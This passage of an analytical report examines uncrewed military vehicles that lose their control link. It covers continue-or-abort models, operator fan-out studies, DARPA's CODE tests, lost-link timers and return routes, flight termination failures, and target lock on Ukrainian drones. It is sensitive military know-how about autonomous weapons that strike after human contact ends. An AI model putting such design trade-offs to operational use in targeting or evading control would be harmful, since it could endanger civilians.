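The link's failure rate does matter to a force deciding whether to pay for a link at all. Suppose c is 5, so that continuing alone is worthwhile. Having an operator whenever the link works then adds (1 − p)(0.2 + 0.04c), or 0.4(1 − p), to the value of each mission. This comes to 0.36 if the link fails on one mission in ten, but only 0.04 if it fails on nine in ten, and 0.04 may not cover the cost of operators and relays. A higher c makes the link more valuable, because the mistakes the operator prevents are more serious.

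### When jamming affects more than the link

The model has used the same onboard figures regardless of why the link failed. This assumes that onboard performance is independent of the link failure, which is often false in war. An enemy who jams the control link may also jam satellite positioning, and the places with the most jamming tend to have smoke, decoys and camouflage too. The relevant figures are the vehicle's success and error rates when the link has failed, which can be much worse than its average rates.

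Suppose the same jamming lowers onboard success to 0.4 and raises the error rate to 0.08. Continuing is then worth 0.4 − 0.08c, and the threshold falls from 12 to 5. A commander who sets c at 8 should let the vehicle continue if a hill has blocked the signal, but should make it abort if an enemy is jamming everything.

The vehicle may not know which kind of link failure has happened. If half of all link failures come with this degradation, average success after a failure is 0.5 and the average error rate is 0.065, so the threshold is about 7.7. Losing satellite positioning at the same moment would be a useful clue, since a hill that blocks the link to the operator seldom blocks the satellite signals too.

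When engineers test a vehicle by switching off only its control radio over a clear range, they measure how it performs when a hill blocks the signal. This can hide how much worse it performs under jamming. To measure that, they have to degrade positioning and vision in the same trial.

### Pricing wrongful attacks

A deeper objection is that lawful and unlawful outcomes do not belong on one scale. With c at 11, continuing scores higher in the model, and eleven successful attacks fully offset one wrongful attack. Someone who believes that destroying tanks can never make up for attacking a hospital will reject every finite value of c, even with better data on the probabilities.

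An alternative is to set a limit on the rate of wrongful attacks before comparing values. If the limit were 0.02, an operator with an error rate of 0.01 could attack, but the vehicle alone could not, however valuable the target. The model would then be used only to rank the options within the limit.

Setting a limit on wrongful attacks still involves a trade-off. A limit of zero would forbid the operator's attacks as well, so somebody has to pick a higher number, and picking 0.02 over 0.01 means accepting more wrongful attacks in exchange for more successes. But a limit stays the same when a more valuable target appears, whereas a single scale lets a sufficiently valuable target justify almost any risk. That is a strong reason to prefer the limit for decisions that software will make out of contact, though it doesn't settle what the law requires.

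### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Onboard autonomy saves operators' time only if one person can look after several vehicles. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a simple estimate, which they called fan-out:

number of vehicles = (time a vehicle can be left alone ÷ time it needs attention) + 1

If a drone can search for nine minutes before it needs an instruction, and giving the instruction takes one minute, one operator can handle an estimated 9/1 + 1 = 10 drones. While the first drone works alone, the operator has time to instruct nine others.

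Olsen and Goodrich themselves pointed out several weaknesses in the estimate. Slowing a robot down lets the operator leave it alone for longer, so the estimate rises even though each robot gets less done. The attention each robot needs also tends to grow with the size of the fleet, because the operator has to remember what each one is doing.

Simultaneous alarms are a worse problem. Ten drones on the schedule above leave the operator no spare time, so alarms that arrive close together form a queue. If all ten lose satellite positioning together, the last one waits nine minutes for help. Jamming causes this kind of failure, as does a fault in the drones' shared software. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues acknowledge in *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multi-Tasking Environments* that their predictions for robot teams hold "under certain independence assumptions".

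Chance alone can cause queues. If each of the ten drones needs attention 10% of the time, independently of the others, then whenever one needs attention there is a 61% chance that at least one other does too.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time to the formula:

number of vehicles = time alone ÷ (attention time + waiting time) + 1

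Two minutes of waiting would cut the earlier estimate from ten drones to four. Waiting includes time in the queue and time before the operator notices that a vehicle needs help.

To measure these delays, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated aircraft on a mission against air defences. Each person completed an easier session with 7 events that required replanning and a harder one with 13. The amount of computer help varied between groups. Including the waiting times lowered the predicted number of vehicles one operator could control by 36% to 67% in the harder session. Problems the operator had not noticed caused 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

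The most automated version armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds. Even with this version, predicted capacity fell by 36%. Another version recommended changes to the schedule, and its users spent so long perfecting it that they missed aircraft in trouble. Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are weak evidence, but the experiment shows that a helpful display can distract operators from the vehicles.

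Fleet size can also change suddenly, for example when an operator takes over a colleague's drones. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished during each clip, and the viewer had to report its colour. Adding or removing two or four drones between clips had no clear effect on accuracy, but adding eight or more lowered it. The task is much simpler than supervising weapons, and Hunt and colleagues note that software could do most such monitoring. They also consider it impractical to set one limit for all swarms, because the number a person can manage varies with the task, the controls and the swarm's behaviour.

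Estimates of how many robots one person can supervise vary widely, partly because some robots need more attention than others. Cummings and Mitchell cite simulations in which one person controlled between 1 and 12 aircraft, while Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* reports that one person successfully supervised more than 100 ground and air robots. A person can supervise a hundred robots if most of them seldom need individual attention, but far fewer if each one needs a separate decision about whether to attack.

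### CODE and the narrow link

One design between full remote control and complete silence keeps a person in charge over a link too narrow for piloting. The best documented example is DARPA's CODE programme. Its 2015 notice to industry, *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE)*, said that uncrewed aircraft needed large crews, could barely react to changes by themselves, and relied on distant equipment for navigation and communication. CODE's remedy was software that would let existing aircraft work as a team, with one locating a target for another or helping it navigate.

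According to DARPA (2015), the vehicles would continually assess themselves and their surroundings and recommend actions to a human mission supervisor, who would approve or reject them. The supervisor could also direct the team.

Short recommendations need little capacity. In *To understand autonomous weapons, think about electronic warfare*, Atherton quotes Paul Scharre, who wrote a book on autonomous weapons, as saying that CODE's developers should count on no more than 50 kbit/s to the human commander. At that rate, the detailed radar image described earlier would take about 100 minutes to send. Scharre thought the link could in principle carry a snapshot of a military object every other second, which would limit each snapshot to 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes. A supervisor might be able to tell a tank from a bus in an image that small, but would have much less evidence than the aircraft's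 own software has.

DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes a three-week series of the programme's flight tests at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Up to six real and 24 virtual aircraft, initially under human supervision, searched for targets behind simulated air defences. When testers denied them communications and satellite positioning, the aircraft kept to the intent of the mission plan and engaged both planned and unexpected targets.

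The final CODE demonstration, in February 2019, used six real aircraft and up to 14 virtual ones in four runs. According to DARPA (2019), earlier aircraft reverted to their last programmed mission when they lost contact, whereas CODE aircraft could share information among themselves and adapt. DARPA then handed the software to Naval Air Systems Command.

These tests are good evidence that aircraft can reallocate tasks without a commander, but they are little help in estimating the model's probabilities. The threats and targets were virtual, and the real aircraft had about a tenth of the speed and performance of those meant to carry the software. The agency that ran the programme reported successful missions in its announcements but gave no rate of wrongful attacks.

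CODE's division of authority also changes when the link fails completely, because the supervisor can no longer receive and approve the aircraft's recommendations. If the aircraft then attacks an unexpected target, its authority to do so has to come from the orders it received beforehand, and the weapon may now count as autonomous rather than semi-autonomous under the American definitions.

### Choosing silence

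CODE was designed for situations in which an enemy cuts the communications link. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Network Optional Warfare* describes a concept in which naval forces choose when to use the link. Ships and uncrewed vehicles stay silent by default and transmit only when a message is worth the risk of detection. They use compressed messages, a shared book of precisely defined signals, and channels that are hard to intercept, such as light. Tactical commanders decide how much each vessel communicates on each mission.

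Radio silence makes the most sense for small vessels near a coast, where they can hide among islands and civilian traffic. An essay on the Naval Postgraduate School's site argues that constant networking suits an aircraft carrier group, which must transmit almost continuously to do its job, but poorly suits large numbers of cheap ships, which depend on stealth to attack first.

Deliberate radio silence impairs a vehicle less than jamming does. A silent boat can still use satellite positioning and receive a recall order, although it can't confirm that the order arrived. In the expected-value model, its onboard performance should stay near 0.6 and 0.05, so the threshold remains at 12 instead of falling to 5. The commander can also schedule the silence for a part of the mission that needs no decisions about force.

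An enemy can use deception to exploit the lack of contact. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020), a project with funding from the weapons maker Raytheon, applies its concept of ethical control to four naval scenarios. In the hardest one, an adversary makes a hospital ship appear to emit a warship's signals. If the defenders respond immediately with a robot swarm, they attack the hospital ship. The report calls this a war crime, although criminal responsibility for a mistake usually depends on what the people involved knew. In the other version of the scenario, the orders require a human to confirm the identification and authorize lethal force, which prevents the automatic counterattack.

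Brutzman and colleagues conclude that well-defined orders and secure messages can preserve human control over long distances and in contested conditions. Their hospital-ship scenario supports a narrower conclusion, because the orders prevent the attack by making the machine wait for a person, who needs a channel to answer. A silent force can follow this rule only if it is willing to break silence before attacking or to let the target go.

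### Aircraft and boats in 2025 and 2026

Onboard route-following and collision avoidance might have kept the U.S. Navy's boats moving during the August 2025 Starlink outage, but nobody could have redirected them.

The U.S. Air Force is dividing the work between aircraft and operator in its collaborative combat aircraft, jet-powered drones meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. Losey (2025) reports in *Anduril’s drone wingman begins flight tests* that the manufacturer Anduril emphasized semi-autonomous piloting when its YFQ-44A first flew in October 2025. Stassis (2026) reports in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* that by July 2026 a YFQ-44A had fired an inert air-to-air missile at a simulated target beyond line of sight.

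The Air Force says that the decision to release a weapon stays with a human operator who has command and control of the aircraft at all times. No link can guarantee "at all times", so the statement makes most sense as a rule that an aircraft without contact may keep flying but may not fire. In the model's terms, it continues the flight and aborts weapon release. The missile test showed that the aircraft and weapon could work together, but a single firing provides almost no evidence about error rates.

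Aircraft that fly autonomously still require plenty of work on the ground. *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (Military Embedded Systems, 2026) describes a July 2026 exercise in Nevada in which crews refuelled YFQ-44As, loaded inert missiles and relaunched the aircraft while the Air Force assessed what it would need at dispersed bases. Counting only the person who supervises the flight therefore overstates how much autonomy reduces staffing.

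Other manufacturers are at a similar stage. General Atomics' FQ-42A was flying with crewed fighters by September, though teaming trials were still to come, according to Trevithick (2026) in *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*. Northrop Grumman's aircraft has also flown autonomously, as Stassis (2026) reported in October in *Northrop Grumman’s YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight*. "Fully autonomous" in that title describes how the aircraft flew, not who would choose its targets. The flight followed an Air Force announcement that it intends to have 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032.

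Those numbers make operator attention a practical concern. In October 2026, the Air Force demonstrated tactical control of one YFQ-44A from an F-22 fighter (Singsit, 2026, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*). The F-22 has a single seat, so the person directing the drone is also flying the fighter. If flying takes half of the pilot's time, the earlier estimate of ten vehicles falls to five, even if no two need help at once.

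## What vehicles are programmed to do when the link is lost

An uncrewed aircraft that loses contact with its operator keeps flying and burning fuel, so engineers give it a lost-link procedure before launch. The procedure defines when the flight computer should treat the link as lost and what it should do next.

### From silence to a declared loss

A control station typically sends the vehicle short signals at regular intervals, even when the operator has no command to give. Each signal that arrives resets an onboard timer. If the timer runs out, the vehicle's computer treats the link as lost and starts the programmed response. If only the downlink has failed, the operator can trigger the same response by switching off the transmitter.

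*Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, a NASA study of large cargo drones by Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues, divides the loss of a link into stages. The link deteriorates, and after a set decision time the aircraft declares it lost. The aircraft then changes the code on its transponder, the radio that identifies it to air traffic controllers, to 7400. It usually keeps to its current route for a fixed period so that controllers can move other traffic. It then begins a response, such as diverting to another airport or circling.

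Small drones use a simpler lost-link procedure. DeltaQuad's manual page *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger* gives a default timer of 60 seconds, after which the drone flies directly to its designated landing place. The operator can instead make it circle, land at once or shut down its controls, or can disable the response. A drone already flying a planned mission continues by default, because its operators may have switched off its transmissions deliberately.

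DeltaQuad warns that if an operator disables the lost-link response, pauses the drone in mid-air and then loses the link, the drone will circle until the link returns or a low battery triggers a different procedure.

### Setting the timer

A timer set too short makes the vehicle abandon its mission over a brief gap in the link, while one set too long lets the vehicle continue without control, perhaps toward a busy airport.

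Suppose a drone flying at 25 m/s loses its link 20 times per flight, for 5 s on average, and that the chance of a loss lasting longer than T seconds is e^(−T/5).

| Timer | Unnecessary responses | Distance flown before responding |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 2.7 per flight | 250 m |
| 30 s | 1 in 20 flights | 750 m |
| 60 s | 1 in about 8,000 flights | 1.5 km |

The last figure depends heavily on which link gaps are assumed. If the drone also passes behind a hill once per flight, and the resulting gaps average 60 s and follow the same kind of distribution, the 60 s timer will run out unnecessarily on more than a third of flights.

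Engineers can look for the timer with the lowest expected cost. Let n be the number of short gaps per flight, m their average length and q the probability of a lasting loss. An unnecessary response costs A, and each second of delay after a lasting loss costs B. The expected cost is

nA e^(−T/m) + qBT

which is lowest at

T = m ln(nA / mqB).

With the 20 gaps above, a lasting loss on 1% of flights, and an unnecessary response judged to be as bad as 60 s of delay, the best timer setting is about 50 s. Judging an unnecessary response to be twice as bad adds only 3.5 s. Doubling the average length of the gaps raises the best setting to 94 s, so measuring the gaps accurately matters more than weighing the errors exactly.

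The formula assumes that every second of delay is equally harmful, which is untrue near a runway. A 2020 working paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, which Sakakeeny and colleagues describe, therefore sets two decision times. An aircraft within 30 nautical miles (56 km) of its departure or arrival airport would wait 30 s, and one farther out would wait 240 s. At 160 knots, the cruising speed of the cargo aircraft in the NASA study, an aircraft covers about 20 km in 240 s.

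### Trying to reconnect

While it carries out its response, the vehicle can try to regain the link by listening on other frequencies, trying a satellite or climbing. Climbing from 100 m to 400 m doubles a drone's radio horizon to about 82 km over smooth ground, which helps if the horizon blocked the signal. If a jammer caused the loss, climbing may make the interference worse by exposing the drone to more jammers.

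When the signal returns, the operator should not necessarily regain full control at once. A weak link may fail again within seconds, and a vehicle that changed course each time would be harder to predict than one that stayed on either route. The operator's information is also out of date. Sakakeeny and colleagues distinguish the return of the link from the end of the lost-link event. Between the two, the pilot and controllers agree on how the aircraft will get back to its route.

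The vehicle shouldn't wait for a steady link before obeying a command to stop, though, because there may be only a few seconds to act. A reasonable compromise would be for it to obey an authenticated stop command immediately but accept a new route only after the link had been steady for perhaps 10 s. Authentication matters because the first signal after a silence may come from someone other than the operator.

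### Five responses in three settings

Most lost-link procedures use some version of five responses: returning, circling, continuing, landing or ending the flight. "Continuing" here means following the planned route, not carrying on with an attack, which raises further questions. An underwater vehicle surfaces instead of landing and sinks instead of ending the flight. The table compares the responses for three vehicles.

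| Response | Surveillance aircraft over friendly land | Armed aircraft over enemy land | Submarine vehicle under shipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Usually good if controllers know the route | Leaves the danger but may reveal the launch site | Depends on navigation without satellites |
| Circle | Gives time to reconnect until fuel runs low | Stays within reach of air defences and perhaps the jammer | Avoids ships if deep enough, but may stay out of contact |
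| Continue | Predictable for controllers | May leave the jammed area or fly deeper into danger | Often sensible, because silence is normal |
| Land or surface | Safe only if there is clear ground below | May hand the aircraft and its weapons to the enemy | May put the vehicle in a ship's path |
| End the flight or sink | Wreckage may hit people | Wreckage and weapons fall on whoever is below | Removes the vehicle from the ships' path but loses it |

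A safe state is a condition that the vehicle can enter and remain in with acceptable risk. Circling isn't a safe state in the long run because every aircraft eventually runs out of fuel. Landing can be safe over friendly ground with a clear field below, but not over enemy land. An underwater vehicle that surfaces under a shipping lane can cause a collision. Returning comes closest to a safe state for the surveillance aircraft, if a runway is open and the aircraft can land by itself.

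Every option in the table has a serious drawback for the armed aircraft. The best choice depends on where the aircraft is, how much fuel it has and whether its weapons can explode in a crash. Ending the flight might be acceptable over empty desert, but over a town it would endanger people.

Surfacing is the submarine vehicle's best chance of restoring radio contact, but it is also dangerous. Large loaded tankers can reach more than 20 m below the surface. A vehicle at 50 m can pass underneath them, but it has to rise through their path to use a radio antenna. If a short timer started the lost-link procedure, the vehicle would surface repeatedly, since it is normally out of radio contact. A better trigger is getting no reply at a scheduled surfacing. If the vehicle is due to surface outside the shipping lane every six hours, for example, the procedure can start there, in safer water.

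No row is acceptable in all three columns, so there can be no universal default. Even one vehicle may need several responses, because an aircraft can cross friendly towns, enemy air defences and empty sea in a single flight. RTCA, an American aviation standards body, published guidance in 2023 that gives separate actions for eight phases of flight, from preflight checks to the period after landing. Planners can similarly set actions for each part of a military mission, though no set of rules will cover every condition.

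### How a return route can reveal the launch site

A drone that flies straight home after losing its link can reveal its launch site. Suppose an enemy jams two drones in different places, and both turn directly toward the same site. Radar can measure their headings, and lines drawn along those headings cross at the site. If each measurement is off by one degree and the site is 20 km away, each line misses it by only about 350 m. That may be close enough for a reconnaissance drone to find the crew.

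Planners can program the drone to land somewhere else or to fly through a waypoint off to one side. For a drone 10 km from home, a waypoint 5 km to the side of the launch site lengthens the trip to about 16 km, and the drone must keep enough energy for the extra distance in reserve throughout its mission. If every drone uses the same waypoint, an enemy can wait there instead.

Predictable behavior therefore helps anyone watching the aircraft. Over friendly territory, that includes air traffic controllers, who need to know where it will turn next. Researchers have tested how much notice controllers need.

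### How long air traffic controllers need

*Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements* (Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues, 2020) describes simulations of lost links run for the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) with 10 working air traffic controllers from seven facilities. The controllers handled high-altitude traffic in 14 scenarios of about half an hour each. In 12 scenarios, an uncrewed aircraft lost its link and later turned onto a new route. In another, the aircraft lost its link but kept to its flight plan, and in the last, no link failed.

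The simulation varied two delays. Controllers learned the new route one or four minutes after the aircraft began transmitting code 7400, and the aircraft turned two or four minutes after that. Controllers received the route automatically on the screen, on paper, or by voice from the remote pilot.

The method of delivery made the clearest difference. Controllers rated overall safety at 9.4 out of 10 with automatic delivery, 8.7 with paper and 7.7 with voice. Reading out a route with seven elements occupied the radio frequency, and the controller then had to type it in. With voice or paper, entering the route took, on average, at least as long as the two-minute delay, so many aircraft turned before the controller had finished. Controllers completed nearly all entries within seven minutes, but one took more than ten.

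Thompson and colleagues recommended that controllers receive the route within two minutes of the loss and that the aircraft then wait at least four minutes before turning, particularly without automation. The entry times support the four-minute wait better than the ratings do. With the longer delay, controllers felt they resolved the lost link slightly more safely (9.0 against 8.7) but rated overall safety slightly lower (8.4 against 8.7). The two-minute limit is an interpolation, since the simulation tested only one and four minutes.

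Automation also created a new way to fail. One controller never entered a new route because he did not notice the marker on his screen. The team suggested adding a sound or a blinking light.

If an aircraft waited four minutes before treating its link as lost, took two more to send its route to controllers and waited another four before turning, it would fly for ten minutes without operator control and cover about 49 km at 160 knots. Controllers can clear a path of that length, but over enemy territory the same straight flight would make the aircraft easier to shoot down.

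An earlier experiment found weaker effects. In *UAS Contingency Management*, Fern, Rorie and Shively had 12 retired controllers manage a simulated sector near Los Angeles. After losing its link, an uncrewed aircraft either continued on its planned path or turned back after one or eight minutes. In another condition, a drop in oil pressure made it land at once. Compared with a normal flight, none of these had a statistically significant effect on losses of safe separation, workload or the flow of traffic.

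The controllers nevertheless had clear preferences. They liked continuing best, then turning back after eight minutes, then turning back after one minute. They liked the emergency landing least, even though it had the lowest average number of separation losses. With only 12 people, that result could easily be chance. Fern and colleagues note that these controllers had long experience of a very busy sector, and that every run included an uncrewed aircraft, so the experiment couldn't measure the effect of its presence.

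### The same rule on different routes

A predictable route can still run through heavy traffic. Sakakeeny and colleagues tested this by simulating 99 flights of a small cargo aircraft into Fort Worth Alliance Airport in Texas, among about 4,700 flights recorded on the morning of January 18, 2022. They simulated 11 flights on each of nine routes. The aircraft continued its flight plan on four routes and followed existing lost-link rules on another four. The ninth route was a more cautious alternative.

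Under those rules, an aircraft that is not already on a standard arrival route flies to the start of its planned landing approach and follows that approach to the runway. For flights from the southeast, the direct line to that starting point crosses Dallas Fort Worth International, one of the world's busiest airports. The cautious route went around the congested area.

The study counted the other aircraft that came too close to each simulated flight, meaning within 1,000 feet vertically and either 5 or 3 nautical miles horizontally. The table gives the medians.

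| Approach and route | Within 5 nautical miles | Within 3 nautical miles |
|---|---|---|
| Southeast, flight plan | 7 | 5 |
| Southeast, lost-link rules | 8 | 6 |
| Southeast, cautious route | 4 | 3 |
| Southwest, flight plan | 6 | 2 |
| Southwest, lost-link rules | 4 | 3 |

For flights from the southeast, the cautious route halved conflicts compared with the existing rules. For flights from the southwest, whether it is better to continue or follow those rules depends on which distance one uses. A simple procedure can therefore work well for flights from one direction and badly for those from another.

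These counts estimate how many aircraft would have had to move aside, either on a controller's instructions or by their pilots' own decision. They do not predict collisions, because the recorded aircraft flew exactly as they had on the day and could not react. Chance also affected the counts. In the most extreme case, flights on a single route met between zero and eight conflicting aircraft, depending on when they flew. Data from one morning at one airport is enough to identify a bad route, but not to choose the best rule for every airport.

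### When the procedure itself fails

These comparisons assume that the aircraft carries out its instructions, which a U.S. Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, failed to do on August 2, 2010. According to Navy statements in FlightGlobal (2010), operators at Patuxent River in Maryland lost contact with it about 75 minutes after takeoff. The helicopter should have returned to base but flew northwest instead.

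The unmanned helicopter travelled 23 miles and entered restricted airspace near Washington, Navy Captain Tim Dunigan confirmed in a statement in The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010). A Navy spokesman cited in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* said it was about 40 miles from the city. IEEE Spectrum, citing The New York Times, says operators took about 30 minutes to regain control. They regained it by switching to another ground control station.

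The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" for the helicopter's failure to follow its programmed procedure. It restricted flights and developed a software change. The programmed response was reasonable, but the software failed to carry it out, and operators recovered the aircraft from a second control station. The fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours since 2006, but that total gives little assurance about lost links because it doesn't show how often the procedure had run or in what conditions. Engineers can check the procedure by deliberately cutting the link at many points during test flights.

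Fern and colleagues present the 2011 loss of an RQ-170, a classified American stealth drone, in the Middle East as another case in which a lost-link procedure did not go as the crew expected. The cause of the loss is disputed, and they cite a news report of analysts who thought the aircraft had probably malfunctioned. The analysts' opinion can't establish whether the procedure failed, the aircraft broke down or somebody interfered with it, so the case is poor evidence for any particular design.

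A lost link may also be a symptom of damage to the aircraft, and a return route is useful only if the aircraft can still fly it. In August 2011, the controller of an American EQ-4B, a high-altitude drone that relayed communications over Afghanistan, lost every data link. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Questions Remain over Cause of Global Hawk Crash*, which summarizes the Air Force investigation, the controller followed the correct steps but could not restore contact. Radar showed the aircraft still flying until it went out of control in ordinary turbulence and fell from 51,000 feet. Investigators could not determine why.

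### The risk of ending a flight

Test ranges often require a flight termination system, which crashes an aircraft on command if the aircraft threatens people outside the range. The system's receiver can act on the wrong signal.

On March 29, 1999, the Air Force lost its second Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, about 20 minutes into a test flight from Edwards Air Force Base in California. The Air Force's notice the next day, *Global Hawk UAV crashes at Edwards* (Baker, 1999), reported that nobody was hurt but gave no cause. NASA's lessons-learned record, *Inadvertent activation of a flight termination system* (1999), states that the aircraft was healthy when it received arm and destruct commands from a range that had no part in its mission.

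The Air Force found that the signal came from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, according to Aviation Week's *Faulty signal caused Global Hawk crash*. A team there was testing the termination command for another flight. The Global Hawk's manufacturer told the journalist Guy Norris that the source was more than 250 km away. The signal could still reach the aircraft, because an aircraft at 41,000 feet (12.5 km) is within radio line of sight of ground transmitters up to about 460 km away.

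The two bases coordinated frequencies only within their own training areas, FlightGlobal reported after the investigation. As its designers intended, the aircraft then shut down its engine, erased classified data and set its control surfaces for a spiral dive, according to Time. The crash destroyed the $45 million aircraft and, as DOT&E later recorded, its sensor suite.

The journalist Ramon Lopez reported that Global Hawks flew again on May 18, after engineers had removed the termination system. This eliminated the danger of another stray command, but it also meant that operators had one less way to bring down an aircraft heading for a town. A termination system that uses coded commands can reject signals meant for other vehicles, but jamming can still block a genuine command.

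NASA's *Inadvertent Activation of a Flight Termination System on an Army Owned Missile* (2001) describes an accident similar to the Global Hawk's. A missile launched from Alaska was flying normally when its termination system destroyed it while controllers were handing over the receiver from a ground transmitter to one on an aircraft.

Designers could avoid relying on a command by making the vehicle destroy itself whenever its link timer runs out. Some rules for weapons do call for self-destruction, but as a general response to a lost link, it would let an enemy bring down the vehicle just by jamming it for longer than the timer. With a 60 s timer, the jammer in the earlier example could bring down any drone that spent more than a minute within 3.2 km of it.

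## Attacks that continue after the operator loses contact

Lost-link procedures mostly specify where a vehicle should fly. But a drone that loses contact while diving at a truck has only seconds to finish the attack or break it off. Many drones in Ukraine now finish it using target lock, in which onboard tracking guides the weapon to a target that an operator has already selected. Other weapons strike a location that planners chose before launch, or search an area for anything that matches a type of target. News reports call all of these weapons autonomous, but people have very different amounts of control over them.

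### Who selected the target

| What the weapon does without contact | Who selected the target | What nobody can correct any longer |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks a selected target | The operator, who saw it on camera shortly before | A wrong lock, or a change in the target since the operator chose it |
| Flies to a planned location and strikes what is there | Planners, who expected the target to be there | An outdated report, a navigation error, or the arrival of civilians |
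| Searches an area for a type of target | Planners chose the type and the area; software chooses the object | All of the above, plus the software's choice |

Attacks on a planned location can involve a lot of human work before launch. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) describes long-range Ukrainian drones that follow routes of more than 1,000 waypoints and compare camera images with stored maps. One operator of the Lyutyi, a drone that attacks Russian refineries, usually receives a minute-by-minute mission plan of 15 to 20 pages, but the final approach is still mainly manual.

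Drones that search an area on their own may still need permission to attack. *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low-contact, high-autonomy drones* describes software from the company Swarmer that lets an operator set a zone in which a group of drones looks for enemy positions, and lets the crew authorize the use of force. A typical group has one reconnaissance drone and two bombers. The software decides whether to attack only if the drones may strike without that authorization.

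The categories can also overlap. A weapon that flies to a planned location and picks one of several objects there is searching a small area. A drone that loses sight of a locked target and looks for it again is also searching.

### How an observation ages

A vehicle with speed v that nobody has seen for a time t can be anywhere in a circle of radius vt around its last known position. The circle's area is π(vt)². The table shows the results for a vehicle that can travel at 40 km/h, or about 11 m/s.

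| Time since the last observation | Farthest the vehicle can be | Area it could be in |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 56 m | 0.01 km² |
| 1 min | 670 m | 1.4 km² |
| 15 min | 10 km | 314 km² |
| 75 min | 50 km | 7,850 km² |

Fifteen minutes is 180 times as long as five seconds, but the area a vehicle could reach in that time is 32,400 times as large, because area grows with the square of the time. A real vehicle mostly keeps to roads, which narrows the possibilities, though most of the other vehicles are on roads too.

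Drone pilots see a delayed image of the target. CSIS reports signal delays of two to three seconds for first-person-view drones, during which a vehicle moving at about 40 km/h travels 22 to 33 m. Onboard guidance can therefore help against a moving target even when nobody is jamming the link.

A drone that loses contact with its operator may still hit the intended building, but the people inside may have left. In 2025, a Ukrainian crew attacking a warehouse in Borysivka that piloted drones had missed lost command of a Bumblebee drone, which kept adjusting its heading and speed until it hit an outside wall. *Ukranian Drones* says it was unclear whether the strike harmed any Russian soldiers, although a Ukrainian soldier expected them to move afterwards. The drone's software had followed the right building, which is much easier than knowing who was in it.

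### Why a brief lock differs from a long search

Two drones with the same recognition software can present very different risks. Suppose the software mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for its target, independently each time. If one drone locks on briefly and two civilian vehicles pass through the picture, the chance of at least one false match is about 2%. If the other drone searches an area that the target has already left and passes over 300 civilian vehicles, the chance is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

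Real errors are not independent, because software that mistakes one model of van for a military truck is likely to do so again. The risk therefore depends heavily on which vans are in the area, but a search still gives the software many more chances to be wrong.

A searching drone also has to decide what each object is, whereas a locked drone only follows an object that a person has already identified. In the earlier model of whether to continue or abort, the error rate should therefore be higher for a searching drone than for a locked one.

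However, a lock can last longer than "the last seconds". CSIS reports that target recognition ranges have grown from 300 m to an average of 1 km in combat, and to 2 km in the best conditions. A drone flying at 60 km/h covers 300 m in 18 s and 1 km in a minute. It needs three minutes to close a 1 km gap on a truck driving away at 40 km/h. Locking on from farther away helps the drone get past a jammer, but lengthens the time in which nobody can stop it.

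During that time, tracking keeps the target's position up to date. It doesn't update the operator's reason for attacking it.

An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* recommends that the operator guide the drone to the target's area before it searches by itself. A drone that flew 200 km alone might have a system error on the way and threaten friendly forces or civilians. At 160 km/h, that flight would also take 75 minutes, and by then the vehicle in the table could be 50 km away.

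### Target lock in use

*The war in Ukraine is spurring a revolution in drone warfare* (2023) describes software that kept a drone on a preselected target despite Russian interference, even if the target moved. Earlier drones that flew to fixed coordinates could not follow a moving target. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, says both sides had been developing drones with target-tracking software since at least mid-2023. The software stores an image of the target and follows it with the drone's camera.

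The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, showed CSIS its version from the pilot's view. When the pilot flips a switch, a red square encloses a moving truck on the screen and the onboard computer takes over. One algorithm follows the truck while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps refining the truck's outline. The module, including its camera, costs about $50 to $100.

Another widely used Ukrainian system, VGI-9, lets the pilot make small corrections after locking on, as long as the link works. It also has a cruise mode, which keeps the drone at the same height, speed and direction while it crosses a jammed area. Cruise mode doesn't follow a target, so the pilot has to find one on the other side.

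This difference makes combat videos hard to interpret. The War Zone's *Automated terminal attack capability appears to be making its way* called the claims about two early videos "a bit overblown", because an autopilot could have held the drones on course after their links degraded. One target was a parked car, which a drone could hit by tracking it or just by flying straight, so viewers can't tell from the video which it did.

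Better evidence of routine use comes from Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who analyses combat experience for Ukraine's 413th regiment of unmanned systems. In an August 2026 Business Insider interview relayed by UNIAN, he called target lock very useful because operators often lose the signal before impact. Many Ukrainian drones now have the function. Zhluktenko's regiment does not sell these weapons, though he works for a military that wants them.

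His account also shows that a drone can lose its link because of the way it attacks, not only because of jamming. An operator controls the Hornet, a medium-range attack drone, through a Starlink terminal, and steep dives and hard manoeuvres sometimes turn its antenna away from the satellites. An operator who knows this can select the target before the dive begins.

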